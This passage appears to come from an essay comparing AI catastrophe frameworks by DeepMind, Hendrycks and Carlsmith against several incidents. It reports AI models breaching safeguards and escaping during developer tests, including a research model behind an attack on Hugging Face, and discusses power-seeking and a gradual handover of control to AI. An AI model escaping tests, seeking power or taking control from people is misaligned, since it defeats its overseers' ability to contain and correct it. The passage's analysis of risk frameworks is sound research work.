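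DeepMind's framework has trouble classifying the leader partly because of what it was designed for, as with the poisoned water supply. But it also has a real gap, because Shah and colleagues evidently wanted to include permanent dictatorship. They could do so consistently by adding a category for harmful developers and noting that the remedies would have to come from outside the company.

The courts in the handover case show a smaller gap in Hendrycks and colleagues' overview, which is meant to cover the main sources of catastrophe. The overview describes people gradually giving up control to AI systems, but none of its four sources accounts for this happening when nobody is competing and the systems are working well.

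The incidents also reveal a gap in how Carlsmith's argument covers power-seeking itself. Premise 4 is about deployed systems, and only his small extra allowance covers earlier escapes. But the breaches at both OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, when developers are most likely to combine a model's full abilities with reduced safeguards. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so an argument limited to damage after deployment would have excluded that model, however much harm it did.
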